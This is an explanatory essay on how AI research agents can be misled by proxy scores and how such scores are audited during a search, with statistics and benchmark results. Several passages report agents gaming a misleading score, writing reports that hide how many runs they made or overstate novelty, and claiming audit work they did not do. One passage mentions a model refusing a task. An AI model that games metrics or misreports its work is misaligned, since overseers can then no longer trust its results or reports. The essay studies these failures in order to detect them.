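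This is the same selection noise that affects any search, except that the agents created it deliberately. The best of ten runs of the same method will score, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Hidden scoring alone would not prevent this, because each score is correct. Readers need to know how many runs there were, which the reports played down or omitted.

The reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the statements were not directly untrue. Someone might therefore check each sentence, find no error and still get a false impression of the research.

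An agent that can recognize a misleading score should be able to avoid some of the mistakes of a conventional search. In InnovationEval, the agents recognized one and exploited it. In AIRA2, an agent instead corrected for one. While predicting magnetic interactions in molecules, it added a second training objective, and the score fell. A keep-or-discard rule would have rejected the change, but the agent saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour limit and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, which raised the score enough for a bronze medal, and later versions reached gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, so it shows that such corrections are possible but not how common they are.

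Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models do machine-learning research without internet access and found large differences in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

More recent models did better on InnovationEval but did not match SDPO. They had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented as its main novelty a change that had contributed little to its score.

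Agents can also misreport simpler work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents reported with what they had read, in tasks such as security audits. The researchers planted four defects among 100 files. In one audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 files, found none of the defects and claimed more than it had done. GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 files, found two defects and didn't report that it had left files unopened. GPT-5.6-luna opened all 100 files and found all four defects. The researchers picked these single runs as clear illustrations, so they can't be used to rank the models. In each run, though, the log of opened files was a better guide to the quality of the audit than the agent's report.

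## Checking the proxy during a search

Hidden evaluation and the reproduction test can show that a score is too high for the run that produced it, but not that five-minute scores have stopped predicting the results of longer runs. Detecting that requires using part of the budget for full evaluations during the search. The records then contain the target as well as the proxy, so silent divergence between them becomes visible. The difficulty is that a reliable check may take many full evaluations.

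### An audit with two samples

Zela and colleagues exposed the DARTS collapse by fully training the search's currently selected architecture every five epochs. A check is more informative if it also fully trains candidates that the search did not select.

1. Save the code and proxy score of every candidate, including the rejected ones, and decide in advance what counts as a full evaluation.
2. Draw a random sample from all the candidates so far and another from the current top tenth by proxy score. Add the current winner.
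3. Fully evaluate all of them under the same conditions.
4. In each sample, compute the correlation between proxy and target, and the regret from choosing by proxy.
5. Repeat whenever the search has doubled in length, drawing again from the new top tenth.

The earlier example of a curved relation, where the target is $P - P^2/4$ for a proxy score $P$, shows why the candidates with the highest proxy scores need their own sample.

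| Candidates | Correlation expected from range restriction alone | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Top tenth | 0.76 | −0.13 |
| Top hundredth | 0.66 | −0.96 |

This proxy would look excellent in an audit of the whole pool. The warning sign is that its correlation with true performance drops much more in the top tenth than range restriction alone would explain.

The current winner belongs in the audit because it may be a rare exploit that a random sample would miss.

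Regret expresses the correlation as lost performance. In the normal model, a sample of *n* candidates with correlation *r* has an average regret of $(1-r)\,m_n$ standard deviations, where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of *n* draws. With ten candidates, the average regret is 1.54 for a useless proxy ($r=0$) and 0.77 for a correlation of 0.5. The regret from a single audit depends heavily on luck, so an average over several audits is more informative.

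Fully evaluating the top sample also helps the search, because testing several strong candidates improves the final choice. The random sample accounts for most of the compute that goes only to checking the proxy, since most of its candidates have no chance of winning.

### How many full evaluations it takes

Suppose the true correlation is *r*, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no correlation. The standard approximation for the number of full evaluations is

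$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2.$$

Applying artanh to the correlation makes its sampling error nearly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. For *r* = 0.5, artanh *r* is 0.549 and *n* is about 29.

Checking the proxy within the top tenth takes more evaluations, because a correlation of 0.5 over the whole pool falls to about 0.23 there. Detecting that weaker correlation takes about 145 evaluations. The next table gives the time for both samples if the evaluations run one after another.

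| One full evaluation | Whole pool (29 evaluations) | Top tenth (145 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 29 hours | 6 days |
| 1 day | 29 days | 4.8 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 years | 12 years |

With hour-long evaluations, the whole-pool check takes as much compute as about 350 autoresearch experiments. That is a lot for a one-night search but reasonable for one that lasts weeks. With month-long evaluations, a group might manage five evaluations. These would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.96 or more, and would detect a correlation of 0.5 about one time in eight.

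So the audit is weakest when evaluating the target takes the most compute, which is also when a search depends most on a proxy. A group whose full evaluation takes five minutes could use the target itself. By contrast, OpenRSI, a research community that turns open model-development projects into tasks for agents, lists 18,432 H100-hours for one agent run on its pretraining task. If a full evaluation took a tenth of that, 29 full evaluations would use nearly three times the compute of the run they were meant to check.

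Even 29 evaluations give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the estimate is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. Detecting a fall from 0.5 to zero between two audits takes about 55 evaluations in each. Larger failures take far fewer, and five or six evaluations would be enough to detect a reversal as strong as the −0.96 in the example.

Researchers can also check the proxy in steps, comparing five-minute runs with one-hour runs and one-hour runs with one-day runs. If the errors at each step are independent, the correlations multiply, so two steps with correlations of 0.8 give 0.64 overall. But the last step, from the longest run they can do to the target, remains unchecked. Prime Intellect gave its agents up to eight days on eight H200 GPUs to speed up the training of a small model, and still had no "strong conviction" that the resulting methods would scale.

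### Cheaper warning signs

Some problems leave traces that a researcher can find with few full evaluations or none.

A program can compute the proxy's correlation with model size or training speed from the search's records. In autoresearch, for example, it could compare each script's val_bpb with the number of tokens it processed in five minutes. If nearly all the accepted edits raised that number, their advantage will probably shrink in longer runs. A strong correlation doesn't prove that the proxy is biased, because larger or faster models may really be better. The proxy can also be biased when the correlation is weak, since a higher learning rate can speed up early learning without changing the model's size or the number of tokens it processes.

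A researcher can test a proxy more directly with a trivial baseline. The parameter-count test applies such a baseline to a whole ranking, but a researcher can also build one candidate that is extreme in a single respect, such as the widest network that fits in memory, and score it with the proxy. If this candidate scores almost as well as the winner of a long search, the proxy may be rewarding that one feature. Even a proxy that beats a trivial baseline can be poor at picking the best candidates, as the activation-overlap score was.

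Reruns with new random seeds measure selection noise. Vysyaraju and colleagues trained one configuration 15 times, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.53 points. With that much noise, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. Agents often skip these reruns. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how human experts and AI models choose machine-learning experiments. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts with the strongest results measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

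Reruns can't detect a consistent bias or a broken scoring function, however, because the error is the same each time.

A second proxy helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two rise together for most of a search and then diverge, at least one has stopped tracking the target. But both may fail together, as scores after five and ten minutes of training probably would for an edit that only speeds up early learning. The search also has to select candidates without using the second proxy, because once it optimizes both, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

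AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning tasks from Bespoke Labs, checks the proxy against a private test score. Agents work to improve a validation score for 24 hours, while the benchmark measures how quickly the private score rises. This can reveal overfitting to the validation set, but not whether a method would still help a larger model, because both scores are for the same submission.

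### Raising fidelity as the search converges

A search can make its proxy more accurate as it goes, instead of auditing one fixed proxy. Successive halving does this by training the surviving candidates for longer.

The reason to check the proxy during a search is range restriction, which weakens the proxy's correlation with the target as the remaining candidates become more similar in quality. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus an independent error. If the remaining candidates vary a third as much in quality as the original ones, the error has to shrink to a third of its size to keep the correlation the same. If the error is only random noise, that takes nine times as many reruns or validation examples. If it comes from short training, repeating the runs won't help, and they have to be longer.

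*Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* (Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes such a system. Its evaluator runs outside the candidates' code and tests every candidate under identical conditions. It uses short or small training runs early in the search and raises their fidelity as the search converges. The researchers added it to MLEvolve, an existing agent framework that searches over a graph of candidate programs.

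On an MLE-bench task about predicting the air pressure in a medical ventilator, the system reached an average error of 0.1354 within 12 hours, better than any earlier method. This was a single run on one task. The system also combines rising fidelity with external scoring, which by itself greatly improved AIRA2's results, so rising fidelity's own benefit is still unknown.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ArchPilot*, keep the length of the cheap run fixed and adjust how much each proxy counts. ArchPilot trains each candidate for one epoch on 10% of the data and then computes three scores:

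- the ordinary validation loss
- a validation score after adding random noise to the inputs
- a validation score after hiding some of the input features

The system ranks candidates by a weighted sum of these scores. It also trains some candidates in full. Once it has five full results, it chooses new weights λ by minimizing

$$\lVert Z\lambda - Y \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \lambda \rVert^2,$$

where each row of *Z* holds one candidate's proxy scores and *Y* holds the full results. The first term measures how badly the weighted proxies match the full results, and the second discourages extreme weights. The program then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. A proxy that has ever failed to run gets a weight of zero.

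If the weights have changed enough, ArchPilot recalculates every candidate's score and restarts the search from the best fully trained ones. Otherwise, it would be comparing scores from different formulas. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a restart can discard promising candidates that the search has hardly explored.

Five results are very few for setting three weights, so the first refit may mostly follow noise. Reweighting also can't remove a bias that all three proxies share. Each one describes a model after a single epoch, so all of them probably favor models that learn quickly. The formula as printed also has no constant term, so unless the program centers the scores first, the weights will depend partly on each proxy's average level and not only on how well it tracks the full results.

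Yuan and colleagues tested ArchPilot on all 75 MLE-bench competitions with 2.5 GPU-hours for each. They compared it with AIDE and ML-Master, two agents that rely on full training runs. All three used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

| | AIDE | ML-Master | ArchPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 59 | 65 | 67 |
| Above the median human team | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Medals | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Gold medals | 8 | 8 | 9 |
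| Average rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.615 |

ArchPilot came first on every measure, but on those that count competitions, it led ML-Master by only one or two. The average rank improved most on the hardest competitions, from 0.726 to 0.650, which fits the idea that proxies help most when full training is slow. But it improved almost as much on the easiest, from 0.393 to 0.333.

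The proxies may also have played a smaller part than the design suggests, because ArchPilot turns them off when less than two hours remain. If each competition ran on one GPU, the proxies would have guided only the first 30 minutes of the 2.5 hours.

The comparison doesn't include a version of ArchPilot with fixed weights, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how well the proxies predicted the full results. The system collects the pairs of scores needed to calculate this, so publishing them would have let readers audit the top candidates without further evaluations.

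### Can agents choose better experiments?

All these checks assume that the agent follows a fixed routine. A capable agent might instead notice that a measurement has stopped being useful and design a better one. TasteVal comes closest to testing this judgement, because it separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding them.

The model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU-hours or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. They measured

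$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed to reach it}}.$$

If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding it for everyone hardly changes the result. The comparison is strict on the model in one respect, because it compares the model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt.

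Opus 5.5 did not achieve that result by inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions.

The result shows that an agent can choose experiments efficiently when it has a good score to follow. Every TasteVal task comes with validation data from the same distribution as the test data, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. An agent that ran small pilot experiments would do well only if the pilots predicted later results, so the multiplier indirectly rewards good proxies. But it doesn't measure how good the proxies were, and no task requires a method to work on a much larger model.

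One of Jaffe and Sherburn's additional experiments comes closer. On four tasks they withheld the validation data and the scoring function, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the test results poorly.

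The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had done the tasks with the scoring function, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it.

An agent could also save compute by predicting results and running only the experiments whose results it is unsure of. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. On their scale, using the run's previous score as the prediction gives an error of 0.61, and random variation in training prevents any predictor from getting below about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. But even a perfect predictor of validation scores would reproduce all their biases.

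More thinking between experiments may improve these habits. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no change.

Agents seem to do worse when they have no score for comparing ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with human preferences, so it doesn't show whose choices would have led to better results.

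An audit also helps only if the agent acts on it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They responded to negative feedback by adding caveats to their findings. An agent like this might report a failed proxy check as a limitation and keep optimizing the same score.

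In November 2026 the startup Synthetic Sciences presented FrontierML, a benchmark of 25 open research problems in which agents have to devise a measure of progress for each problem. According to Radar Digital's article *FrontierML*, agents have 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs per problem, and they must also decide how far to trust their measurements. A hidden evaluation then scores the final model or method. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of five models, with an average normalized score of 0.523, but no model reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem.

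A low score on FrontierML could come from a misleading metric, a weak idea or a mistake in the code, and the final result alone doesn't distinguish them. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with complete records of what the agents did. If someone ran the hidden evaluation on the intermediate versions, they could compute the correlation between each agent's own metric and the target. The same check would take less work on TasteVal, which already records a hidden test score for every submission. In the runs without a scoring function, comparing those test scores with the agents' own scores would show how good a proxy each agent had built.
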